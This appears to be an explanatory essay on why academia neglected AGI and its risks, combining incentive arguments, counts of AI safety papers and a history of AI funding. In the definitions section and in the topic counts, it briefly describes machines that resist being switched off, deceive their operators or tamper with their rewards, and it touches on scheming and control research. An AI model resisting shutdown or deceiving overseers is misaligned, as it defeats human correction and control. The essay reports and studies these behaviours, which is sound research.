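# Why universities did little research on AGI and its risks, and what a century of changing academic incentives explains

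## What AGI risk is and how academic research is organised

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. AGI risk is the possibility that such a system, or a more capable one, causes a catastrophe, up to the loss of human control and human extinction. The mathematicians Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who all held university posts, raised this concern in the first decades of computing. Few academics took it up for a long time afterwards, and much of the sustained work happened at small charities, a few unusual institutes and, later, companies.

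A common explanation for academia's neglect of AGI and its risks is that universities, funders and journals reward other work, and do so more strongly now than they did a century ago. There are competing explanations. The complaint that academia ignores AGI describes machine learning departments before about 2022 much better than it describes them in 2026.

### Four overlapping terms

The goal of building AGI is older than the term, which Mark Gubrud used in a 1997 paper. Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, without knowing of Gubrud's work, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Many definitions have followed, and they differ mostly over which people the machine has to match. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as AI that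 does most cognitive work as well as humans, including most economically valuable remote work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and scores systems on ten cognitive domains. It gave OpenAI's GPT-4 27% and its successor GPT-5 57%. Burnell and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, propose ranking a system against a sample of adults with at least a secondary education, separately for each of ten mental faculties. A system that beat the median person on nine of them but failed the tenth would still have a serious gap. One research question about AGI is how to test a machine's knowledge of its own thinking, a faculty for which Burnell and colleagues found existing tests badly lacking.

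Research on AGI risk covers what could go wrong with such systems and how to prevent it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which 29 national governments support, surveys the evidence on dangers including cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. In a loss-of-control scenario, AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. This would require systems that can undermine control, that tend to do so, and that people have deployed where they can do damage. Experts disagree about all three conditions, which is why some call extinction plausible and others dismiss it.

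A typical question in this area is how to design a goal-seeking machine that lets its operators switch it off. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) summarises why this is difficult. If the machine places too little value on being switched off, it resists. If it places too much, it has a reason to behave so badly that its operators switch it off. If its designers make it exactly indifferent, it has a reason to take large gambles and force a shutdown unless the gamble turns out very well. Researchers can work on this problem without a large computer.

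AI safety research is broader than research on AGI risk. It covers making AI systems behave as intended and preventing serious harm from them, whether or not AGI is involved. One current question is how to test a model that can recognise when it is being tested. But Casper and colleagues also list keeping images of child abuse out of training data as a priority, and that problem is unrelated to superhuman machines.

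AI ethics research studies harms that AI causes to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. A well-known question is whether an algorithm already used in health care refers Black patients for extra help less often than equally ill white patients. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) reports that safety researchers tend to trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to trace it to the institutions and history around the machine. Roytburg and Miller also built a co-authorship network from conference papers and found that over 80% of collaborations were between researchers in the same group.

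These boundaries are not fixed, and moving them changes how neglected the field appears. One example is robustness, the study of whether a system still works on inputs unlike its training data. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential research agenda, made it one of five core safety problems. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, reserves "safety" for work on highly capable systems and puts the robustness of narrow or deployed models in a separate category. A professor's ten years of work on robust image recognition would therefore count as AI safety research only under the first scheme.

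### From an idea to a permanent post

Suppose an assistant professor of computer science wants to work on the off-switch problem. In principle, she is free to do so. Unlike a doctoral student, she doesn't need a willing supervisor, and she can start immediately with just pencil and paper.

She soon needs grants to pay for students, equipment and often part of her own time. She writes a proposal to a public agency, which sends it to other specialists for scores and comments. Agency officials then choose which proposals to fund, usually staying close to the specialists' ranking. Legislators and ministers set the budget and sometimes the themes, but they rarely have a say in individual projects.

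Once she has results, she picks a place to publish. In most disciplines that means a journal, whose editor can reject the paper without sending it to referees (a desk rejection). In machine learning it more often means a large annual conference. If the paper passes the first check, a few specialist referees review it, normally unpaid and anonymously. They recommend whether to accept it, and the editor or conference chairs decide. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes overworked referees handing the job to ChatGPT, to the point where ICML, one of the main conferences, publicly condemned the practice. Kevin Munger, writing in Asterisk's *Saving Academics from Themselves*, thinks peer review is breaking down under the number of submissions. Machine learning researchers now commonly post a paper online before submitting it, so their colleagues may have read and argued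 about it months before the referees report.

Other researchers then decide whether to cite the paper. This step has no committee or deadline, but it does much to determine which papers gain recognition. Citations come from people working on related questions, so if only twenty people study off-switches, an excellent paper on them may collect fewer citations than a routine one on image recognition.

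Her next job depends on a hiring committee of professors, who read her publications and letters of recommendation before the department votes and a dean approves. Departments mostly advertise posts by subfield (computer vision, say, or databases), so a topic that belongs to no subfield has no posts of its own. Several years after she is hired, the university decides whether to give her tenure, a permanent post. The department asks outside specialists to judge her work and then votes, and the university's leadership confirms or overrules the vote. She normally has to leave if she is refused. With tenure, her salary is secure and she can work on off-switches whatever her colleagues think, though she still needs another grant to pay a student to help her.

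So academics in established specialities near her own have the most influence at almost every stage after the first. There is a good reason for this, since nobody else could tell whether her proof is correct. But it also means that when a question has no speciality of its own, there is no obvious group of academics to judge work on it.

Universities worked differently in the 1920s, though they varied a great deal between countries. They taught a small fraction of each generation, whereas universities in rich countries now often teach half or more. Fees, endowments, state subsidies and gifts from patrons or foundations paid for research, and professors seldom had to win a national competition before starting a project. Many journal editors decided on their own which papers to publish, perhaps after consulting a colleague. A senior professor's recommendation could be enough to secure an appointment,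 and nobody counted citations. By the 2020s, outside referees, competitive grants and publication counts had replaced many of these practices. The older system gave established scholars more freedom to pursue unusual questions, but it excluded a great many people because of their sex, religion or class.

### Four explanations

According to the incentive explanation, academics neglected AGI because the steps from grant to tenure reward other work. The economist Robin Hanson makes the general case in *Academia's Abstraction Failure*. He compares research topics to a landscape with a few crowded cities and a vast empty countryside. Journals, funding programmes and jobs are in the cities, so someone who finds something important in the countryside has nowhere to publish it and no post to apply for. Academics also crowd into topics that let them show mastery of prestigious methods. Hanson argues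 that outsiders can't correct this because academics used grants, tenure and peer review to take control of how their work is judged. His argument doesn't depend on his figure that only about 2% of academics could say why their research is nearly the most cost-effective available. That figure deserves no weight because, as a reader pointed out, it came from a Twitter poll open to anyone.

A commenter on the online forum post *The role of academia in AI Safety* argued more narrowly that the need to publish pushes people towards work that current systems allow and subproblems they can finish quickly. The poster agreed but thought this pressure was useful, because universities demand well-defined problems and concrete solutions, and AI safety had too few of either. If this is right, the academic reward system may have filtered out vague problems more than important ones.

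Incentives can also push researchers toward AGI. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that money, luck and hype lead researchers to adopt goals with too little scientific or social merit, and AGI is their leading example. A useful explanation based on incentives must therefore include when they discouraged work on AGI and when they began to encourage it.

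According to the disbelief explanation, academics considered the idea and judged it wrong or premature, and many said so. The astronomer Martin Rees placed two prominent people who predicted superhuman AI at or beyond the "visionary fringe". Burden and colleagues, who work on these risks themselves, call that judgement perfectly reasonable for its time. The Noema essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely and gives priority to present harms. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to the concept of AGI itself, because people who use the term do not share a goal. Krueger (2023), in *Facing AI extinction*, now urges colleagues to take the danger seriously, but before the 2012 breakthroughs in neural networks he did not expect human-level AI in his lifetime. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from 2019, Hanson also argued that it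 was the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk, since people would know more later and the effort had other uses. His argument is compatible with the view that academics generally choose topics badly.

One explanation is that universities lacked the resources to study AGI. Transformer reports that a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 graphics processors and hundreds of millions of dollars to train, whereas less than a decade earlier a university group could train a language model on a handful of processors. AI companies also keep their best models closed, and the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. These are good reasons for an experimenter to leave academia, but they do little to explain why a philosopher would have ignored the subject in 1985.

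The last explanation, relabelling, is that much of the premise is wrong because academics did engage with AGI and its risks, but late or under other names. A commenter summarised the argument of *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a post on a forum of the effective altruism movement (which has paid for much of the work on AI risk outside universities). Work on making AI more capable overlaps with work on making present systems safe, which overlaps in turn with work on the safety of future ones, so the subject is less neglected than its advocates suppose. The commenter accepted that there was some overlap but doubted that most of the academic fields on the post's list mattered much for AGI. The explanation depends on answering that doubt, because overlap is easy to assert and someone has to show that a given paper on robustness or proof about software helped with AGI safety.

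The four explanations lead to different expectations about who stayed away and what brought them back.

| Explanation | Who stays away | What changes the amount of research | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Mainly people who still need a grant, a job or tenure | New funds, journals and posts, even without a technical advance | Tenured scholars with secure money ignore the subject just as much |
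| Disbelief | Doubters of every rank, however secure | Better AI systems or better arguments | Many academics privately rate the risk as serious and still avoid it |
| Resources | Experimenters who need large models; theorists carry on | Rising costs push work out of universities; cheap access brings it back | Theory was just as scarce when computing was cheap |
| Relabelling | Fewer people than it seems | Wider search terms reveal more work; old topics take new names | The adjacent work turns out to have little bearing on AGI |

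If changes in academic incentives since the 1920s explain why universities neglected AGI, then the neglect of other awkward new subjects should also have worsened as competition for grants and posts grew. Scholars with unusual funding should have been more willing to risk working on such subjects, as they were at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before it closed.

The recent growth in safety research does little to show which explanation is right. By Silva's count, safety papers rose from 0.5% of those accepted at ten AI conferences in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Over those years AI systems improved, which could have reduced disbelief. Money and jobs also arrived, which could have changed incentives, and the word "safety" became fashionable, which could have led researchers to relabel their work. A lack of resources looks like a weaker explanation, because safety papers multiplied while leading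 models became more expensive, although company researchers publish at the same conferences and may account for part of the increase. Beliefs and incentives are also hard to separate within one person, because a professor who has never had a reason to read about AGI will probably say, sincerely, that the subject has no merit.

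## How much research is published on advanced AI and its risks

In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a chart of the number of academic papers on several topics, which showed more papers on dung beetles than on human extinction. He had taken the figures from Scopus, a large database of academic publications, in August 2012. Vox later quoted his colleague Anders Sandberg making the same comparison and called it a bizarre state of affairs.

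Which topic appears to have more papers depends a lot on how one searches. In *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?*, a forum post from February 2019, the poster repeated the comparison in Google Scholar for papers published since 2018. "Dung beetle" and its plural returned 1,830 results, and "human extinction" returned 449. Adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" raised the extinction total to 940, and adding asteroid detection, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts raised it to 1,180. Excluding bare citations reduced the dung beetle total to 1,080, which was fewer than the extinction total. But in a sample of the results, all the beetle papers were about beetles, while many of the extinction papers had nothing to do with extinction, so dung beetles again came out as the topic with more papers.

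More careful counts now exist for research on both dung beetles and existential risk. In *Spatial and temporal trends in dung beetle research* (2025), Hemmings, Evans and Andrew gathered 4,145 peer-reviewed articles going back to 1933. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Jehn, Engler and colleagues found 3,437 documents that mention existential or global catastrophic risk. They kept 1,105 after removing those on other subjects (some used "existential risk" about a patient's illness) and those that shared few references with the rest. Output rose from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. These documents covered AI more than any other danger, with climate change close behind.

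Dung beetles still have more papers, but the comparison proves less than it seems to. As Jehn and colleagues point out, the research relevant to global catastrophes is much larger than the research that uses these terms. A paper on pandemic vaccines can help prevent a catastrophe without mentioning one. The comparison also assumes that dung beetles are a trivial subject, but they return nutrients to the soil of grazing land, which covers about a quarter of the planet's ice-free land. Bostrom's chart is decent evidence that human extinction was not yet a recognisable academic speciality in 2012, but it doesn't show how many papers there should have been, and it wasn't about AI in particular.

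### Counts of AI safety papers

The widest count of AI safety research comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, which trained a machine learning model to identify safety articles in a database covering every field. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, researchers published about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. ETO used a very broad definition that includes most topics people associate with AI safety or security. The number of safety articles published per year grew 312% over the period, but the rest of AI research was growing too.

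ETO also found that the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. This is some evidence against the idea that a lack of citations kept researchers away. It is not decisive, because a few famous papers can raise an average and such a broad category contains many popular topics, so a paper on off-switches could still have gone uncited.

Silva and Serena Oduro looked at fewer papers and used their narrower definition, which covers only highly capable systems. They collected 69,290 main-track papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025: four in machine learning, three in language processing and three in ethics. They used a language model to classify each paper, based on its title and abstract, as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. There were 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of the total), 160 in 2023 (1.5%), 580 in 2024 (4.0%)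 and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). In 2025 safety overtook ethics, which had 1,213 papers. The conferences nearly tripled in size over these years, so the thirteenfold rise in safety's share is a better measure of its growth than the 38-fold rise in the number of safety papers.

A public tracker released in 2026 covers only the three big machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model classified 2,328 of the tracker's 55,794 accepted papers as safety papers. Their share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which is held at the end of the year.

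Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI instead uses keyword searches to count papers on "responsible AI", a category that combines safety and security with fairness, privacy and explainability. Its *AI Index Report 2026* found 329 such papers at six conferences in 2019, 1,278 in 2024 and 1,521 in 2025. Security and safety was the largest group in 2025, with 641 papers, up 23% from 2024.

| Count | Papers covered | What qualifies | Method | Result |
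|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI articles with English titles and abstracts, 2018–2023 | Almost anything linked to AI safety or security | Trained classifier | About 45,000 (2%) |
| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 papers at 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | Safety, including robustness and explainability | Keywords, then a language model | 2,874 on safety alone (2.8%), 609 mixing safety and ethics |
| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 papers at ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Safety of highly capable systems | Language model, two stages | 2,182 (3.1%) |
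| The 2026 tracker | 55,794 papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 | Safety of highly capable systems | Language model | 2,328 (4.2%) |
| Stanford HAI | Papers at six conferences, 2019–2025 | Safety, security, fairness, privacy, explainability | Keywords | 1,521 in 2025 (about 8% at the general conferences) |

### Why the figures differ

The figures of 2%, 6.4% and 8.3% mostly describe different years. Up to the end of 2023, Silva and Oduro's count includes 320 safety papers out of 34,617, or 0.9%. That is less than half of ETO's 2% for roughly the same period, as one would expect from Silva and Oduro's narrower definition. ETO's figures end just before the steepest growth, so they are a poor guide to 2026.

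The gap between 6.4% and 8.3% has a similar explanation. Without 2019 and 2026, the tracker has about 1,320 safety papers, around 3% of what its three conferences accepted in the six years Silva and Oduro studied. Their figure across ten conferences is 3.1%. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because both projects sorted papers into nearly the same four classes and used versions of the same language model, DeepSeek. If that model misclassifies a certain kind of paper, both counts will probably contain the same mistake.

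Differences in definition make these estimates harder to compare than differences in the years covered. Roytburg and Miller also arrived at roughly 3%, using a list of 114 safety keywords and then a different language model. But when Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers that appear in both datasets, they found that the two teams were largely counting different papers as safety. Silva and Oduro put only 27% of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers in their own safety class, with 31% in reliability, 32% in general machine learning and 10% in ethics. Roytburg and Miller count robustness, uncertainty and formal verification as safety. Their keywords also catch papers that use "safety" in another sense, such as work on learning algorithms that act conservatively. The two teams agreed on 81% of the ethics papers, so the disagreement is specifically about what counts as safety.

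The AI Index is harder to reconcile with the others. Stanford HAI reports that responsible AI has stayed at around 8% of papers at the general conferences since 2019, while the language-model counts show safety growing very fast. Fairness and privacy make up a large part of the category, which would dampen any rise in safety. But that can't fully explain the difference, because Silva and Oduro found that ethics held steady as a share of all papers rather than shrinking as safety grew. Stanford HAI's use of keywords may be part of the reason. It found 641 security and safety papers at six conferences in 2025, half of Silva and Oduro's 1,282 at ten, although its category sounds broader. A keyword search can miss papers that use newer terms, and can wrongly count papers where "alignment" means lining up two images. The language-model counts are probably the better guide for safety.

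### How accurate the classifiers are

Silva and Oduro tested their classifier more thoroughly than the tracker's builders did. They gave a sample of papers to a second language model from a different developer, with the same instructions. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics 98% of the time. They agreed 85% of the time on the next step, which was to decide whether safety or ethics was a main aim of the paper or a side note. Most papers pass this second test, so two models that passed nearly every paper would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Another measure, which works better when one answer dominates, was 0.79.

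One of the two researchers then read the abstracts on which the models disagreed. For the main-aim test, the reader sided with the original model in 29 of 34 cases. For the initial screening, the reader sided with it in only 12 of 30, and in the other 18 it had kept a paper that it should have dropped. Silva and Oduro had reasonably told it to keep doubtful papers, because the later step could remove them. But the reader was judging their own project. Also, nobody checked papers on which both models agreed, so any mistake the models shared is still in the data.

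Errors like these affect the total more than the trend. The total of 2,182 could easily be off by a few hundred. But the growth can't come from the screening alone, because the lenient screening and the stricter final count rise together, 1.5 to 2 percentage points apart.

The tracker's builders published the model's reasoning for every paper and asked readers to report mistakes. They say the boundary between safety and neighbouring topics, such as hallucination and fairness, is inherently fuzzy. ETO warns that its classifier sometimes includes papers that don't belong and asks readers to treat its numbers as estimates. All of these classifiers work from titles and abstracts, so they measure how researchers present their work. Adding a sentence about safety to the abstract of an ordinary paper on language models could get it counted.

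### How much of this is about AGI risk

Very little of it is directly about AGI risk. In the tracker, four topics make up 1,698 of the 2,328 safety papers, or 73%:

- interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model (657 papers)
- alignment training, which means training a model to behave as people want (457)
- adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs designed to fool a model (298)
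- red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses (286)

Scheming and deception, the study of whether AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own, has 34 papers. Control, which aims to keep a system safe even if it is working against its operators, has 9, and strategy and forecasting has 8. Another 55 papers are on tests for dangerous capabilities, 27 on the mathematical theory of goal-seeking agents, 5 on models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, and 3 on biological weapons risk. Together, these topics have 141 papers, which is 6% of the safety papers and about 0.25% of all papers the three conferences accepted.

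Silva and Oduro found even fewer, classifying just 28 of 2,182 papers as being about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. More than a third of the safety abstracts they studied don't describe any harm.

This count is arguably too narrow, because a method for reading a model's internal workings might one day expose a deceptive AGI, even if the researcher didn't intend that. The tracker also has 164 papers on scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves and is clearly relevant to AGI. Including them raises the share from 6% to 13% of safety papers. Counting interpretability papers as well would require judging what each one is useful for. The tracker's builders considered scoring papers for their relevance to existential risk, but found that language models did this badly and that people sometimes contradicted each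 other. The relabelling explanation depends on this judgement, and nobody has found a reliable way to make it for thousands of papers.

Research on the theory of goal-seeking agents, which includes the off-switch problem, has hardly grown: Silva and Oduro's percentages work out at about six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025. They write that it "almost disappeared", but only its share of safety papers fell, from 17.6% to 0.6%, because other safety research multiplied. A lack of computing power can't have held the theorists back.

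Bostrom similarly worried in 2013 that if more money became available for existential risk, too much of it might go to lesser risks that an established discipline could study with its usual methods, at the expense of subjects like machine superintelligence. Interpretability and red-teaming suit machine learning's usual methods very well, and 94% of the safety papers Silva and Oduro studied rely on automated metrics. But work in these two areas isn't quite the study of lesser risks that Bostrom had in mind, and some of the researchers doing it are thinking about superintelligence.

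Older and broader samples have the same gap. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two academic databases for papers that combine AI terms with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed the references of 11 influential papers. They finished searching in November 2023 with 2,783 candidates and kept 383. Each paper they kept had to state a clear need for safe AI and offer something useful beyond a single application.

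The 383 papers fall into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails because some of its training labels are wrong. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes nearly everything an AGI risk researcher would look for first, namely work on machines that resist correction, rewrite their own code or tamper with their own rewards, and a few papers on extinction. The search terms partly explain this ranking, since a search for "robust" returns many papers on noisy data.

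Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that it is a mistake to treat AI safety as mainly about existential risk, because most peer-reviewed safety work continues an older engineering tradition of making systems reliable. They describe the papers correctly, but the same data could also support the view that academics neglected AGI risk, because a field can publish hundreds of papers on safety and only a handful on losing control of AI.

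Their sample also leaves out most preprints and all discussion on online forums, where much of the writing about AGI risk has appeared. The conference counts have a similar limitation, since Silva and Oduro left out workshops, journals and company reports. These omissions are partly an advantage here, because the complaint is about what universities publish and reward. But the figures measure only how far the subject has entered the academic record, not how much work people have done on it.

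The counts also include only accepted papers. The three conferences in the tracker accept between 20% and 30% of submissions, and nobody has published a matching count of the rejected ones. If there were only 34 papers on scheming, that could be because few people wrote about it or because referees rejected the rest. We would expect a low number under either the disbelief or the incentive explanation. None of the conference counts begins before 2019, so they cover only the last few years of the neglect they might help explain. They also leave out the journals where economists, political scientists and philosophers mainly publish.

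### Who writes the papers

About 600 of the tracker's roughly 2,300 safety papers had a connection to a listed safety organisation, training programme or funder. The list includes AI companies such as Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The tracker's builders searched each paper's first page and acknowledgements for names on the list, then used a language model to check every match.

That share has fallen as the field has grown. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers (56%) had a tie to a listed organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. The 2019 share is imprecise because one more or one fewer tied paper would have moved it by 11 percentage points. The builders also estimate that they missed about 10% of the ties, and a fixed list will tend to miss newer organisations, but these gaps are far too small to account for the other 804 papers in 2026. Most of the recent growth came from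 researchers with no visible connection to the groups that had promoted the subject, although some work for companies that aren't on the list.

MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, led 48 papers, the most of any listed organisation. Mila, an academic institute in Montreal, led 46, although the builders admit that they were generous in assigning papers to it. Google DeepMind led 42 but had at least one author on 107. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder close to effective altruism, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, about 5% of the total. The next charity on the list appears in 10. Charitable money didn't directly pay for most of the papers, though it may have started many careers in the field.

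In ETO's data for 2018 to 2023, 30% of AI safety articles had an author at an American organisation, 18% had one in Europe and 12% had one in China. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford published the most. Stanford HAI counted 788 responsible-AI papers from the United States and 322 from China in 2024, then 394 from the United States and 812 from China in 2025. The institute considers this consistent with China's lead in AI publishing overall, but it is odd for two countries to almost exactly swap totals in one year, and it would be wise to wait for the 2026 figures before drawing conclusions.

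## How AI researchers came to set general intelligence aside, 1950–2014

By 2019, when the conference counts begin, academics had been writing about machines that outthink people for nearly seventy years. Alan Turing made human-level intelligence an explicit goal in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Burden and colleagues point out that he admitted he had no very convincing arguments for his views, and defended publishing them because conjectures suggest useful lines of research. In a 1951 lecture, he said thinking machines would soon outstrip us, and that at some stage we should expect them to take control.

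In 1960 Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that a machine may act too fast for its operators to intervene, so they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. In 1965 I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at every intellectual task designs a still better machine, and so on. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, he wrote, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

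AI became a field of its own with a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. The organisers started from the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The field's name comes from their grant proposal (Bender 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). *What Was Artificial Intelligence?* compares the field's early manifestos to corporate mission statements, aimed at funders such as DARPA, the US military's research agency. A grand goal probably helped to win grants at this stage.

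Some early researchers took the danger seriously too. In 1972 Donald Michie, who worked on AI at Edinburgh, polled 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field. Müller and Bostrom (2016) report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that about half of those who answered a question on machines eventually taking over human affairs called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". This counts against the disbelief explanation, because many people who saw a real risk did little research on it. Burden and colleagues' history mentions only two works on the danger between Turing's paper and a 1993 essay, Good's article and Lukasiewicz's *The Ignorance Explosion*. But many of those polled may have thought they had plenty of time, since 42% expected human-level machines to take more than fifty years.

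### Forecasts that failed

Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 Good guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an ultraintelligent machine to 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

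Muehlhauser (2016), who checked many of these forecasts in their original context for Open Philanthropy, found that early researchers were optimistic but that people often exaggerate how much. Simon's best-known forecast was that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep many jobs in which they had a comparative advantage. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article makes at least one basic error, calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Most early AI papers gave no date for human-level AI.

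The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus predicted the disappointment in a 1965 report that compared AI to alchemy and described a pattern of dramatic success on easy tasks, followed by diminishing returns. He wrote that by the field's standard of progress, the first man to climb a tree could claim to be on his way to the moon. The Stanford AI researcher Nilsson explains in his history *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010) that Dreyfus was objecting to the methods of the time and accepted that a device working exactly like a brain could in principle be intelligent. Muehlhauser thinks that Dreyfus was largely right, and that AI researchers hardly answered him and often misrepresented him when they did.

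### How funders moved the field towards narrow tasks

The US Defense Department paid for much of the early American AI research. In November 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the department from paying for basic research unless it had a "direct and apparent relationship" to a particular military purpose. AI research then turned toward applications, according to Nilsson because AI methods had become good enough for realistic uses and, perhaps more importantly, because the military sponsors had to comply with the amendment. Even university researchers doing basic research often had a particular application in mind.

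DARPA's speech programme is an example of this. In 1970 Larry Roberts of DARPA wanted a system that could understand continuous speech over the telephone, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, by 1973. A study group of researchers instead proposed a system that would use a good microphone and understand 1,000 words in a highly artificial grammar, with an error rate below 10%, by 1976. DARPA then spent about $3 million a year on the programme for five years. One contractor, BBN, built a system that responded correctly to 41% of its test sentences and nearly correctly to another 23%. DARPA could measure how far BBN had fallen short, which it could not have done for a project to build a thinking machine.

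Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge specialist in fluid dynamics, to assess AI. His 1973 report supported advanced automation and computer studies of the nervous system. He strongly criticized the area between them, in which he included robotics, language processing and most of the field's basic research. AI programs solved problems by searching through possible steps, and Lighthill argued that on real problems the possibilities would multiply too fast. A sliding-tile puzzle has 181,440 reachable positions with eight tiles, about ten trillion with fifteen, and nearly eight trillion trillion with 24. The objection was a good one in 1973, but by 1996 two researchers had found the shortest solutions to a set of 24-tile puzzles by using better estimates of how far each position was from the goal.

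According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government ended support for AI in all but two universities. Michie's robot project at Edinburgh was among those cut, and he complained that the report had "stigmatised as bad science" the work of talented young people. Researchers could still get support if they tied their work to a product or to the study of the brain, but the work closest to general intelligence suffered most.

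Total funding held up better than these stories suggest. In his chapter *Boomtimes*, Nilsson writes that the promise of applications sustained support from government and industry, and he calls 1975 to 1985 a boom. Much of the excitement was about expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. One that configured computer orders saved its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. But expert systems had no common sense. John McCarthy, who had helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, reportedly told a medical system that a male patient had undergone amniocentesis, a test done in pregnancy, and the system accepted this as valid.

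The boom ended in the late 1980s. DARPA's budget for basic AI and its Strategic Computing programme fell from $47 million in 1987 to $31 million in 1989, while Carnegie Mellon received more for speech understanding and self-driving vehicles. The AI Now Institute compares Strategic Computing to today's promises of AGI, but Muehlhauser concludes from sources from the time that the hype of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial systems. If he is right, the second collapse had little to do with human-level AI, but it still left researchers more afraid of overpromising.

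Funding cuts explain much of the change in what researchers built, but not why they also stopped making predictions, which need no grant. Muehlhauser knew of only three published forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. He warns that the known forecasts may be a heavily biased sample, because most of them were easy to find. Still, the scarcity of forecasts suggests that researchers had lost confidence or were afraid of embarrassing themselves.

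### The fear of looking like a crank

AI researchers had reason to be afraid. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Laboratories wrote that most people in speech recognition were behaving like "mad scientists and untrustworthy engineers". The AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that his field had always been on the border of "crackpottery". Edsger Dijkstra, one of the most admired computer scientists of his generation, wrote in *A somewhat open letter to Nils J. Nilsson* that he considered automatic theorem proving respectable, and that this was about the best he could say of AI. AI researchers shared departments with people like Dijkstra and needed their votes for jobs and tenure.

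At a 1984 conference panel, McDermott warned colleagues that inflated expectations could bring on an "AI winter" and urged them to discipline themselves. For a young researcher, the safest discipline was not to mention human-level AI. Proposing a thinking machine invited comparison with Simon's chess prediction, whereas a better speech recogniser would only raise questions about error rates. If enough careful researchers avoided the subject, the people still discussing it would increasingly be those with no academic reputation to lose, which would give other careful researchers even more reason to avoid it.

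In a passage quoted in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Nilsson complains that concern for respectability had a "stultifying effect" on some colleagues. They had turned from "strong AI", which tries to mechanise human-level intelligence, to "weak AI", which aids human thought. Bostrom adds that Minsky, McCarthy and Patrick Winston, all prominent figures from the field's early decades, made similar complaints. The incentive explanation predicts that such complaints would come from people like these, whose secure positions let them say what they liked. But they had also entered the field when its goal was human-level intelligence, so they may just have kept their early beliefs.

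Nilsson had been trying to revive the goal for years. *Eye on the Prize* (1995) described the field's shift from general problem-solvers to highly specialised programs and predicted that it would soon turn back. Ten years later, in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), he proposed measuring progress by the share of paid human jobs that machines could do acceptably. His sample of jobs included receptionist, roofer's helper, paralegal and marriage counsellor. He expected even colleagues who wanted human-level AI to call the test far too difficult, and he asked in reply what they thought "human-level" meant. This "employment test" gave the subject a measure that an economist or a funder could understand, which it had lacked. But public ridicule continued. Kassan's *A.I. Gone Awry*, published in *Skeptic* magazine, called the whole quest futile.

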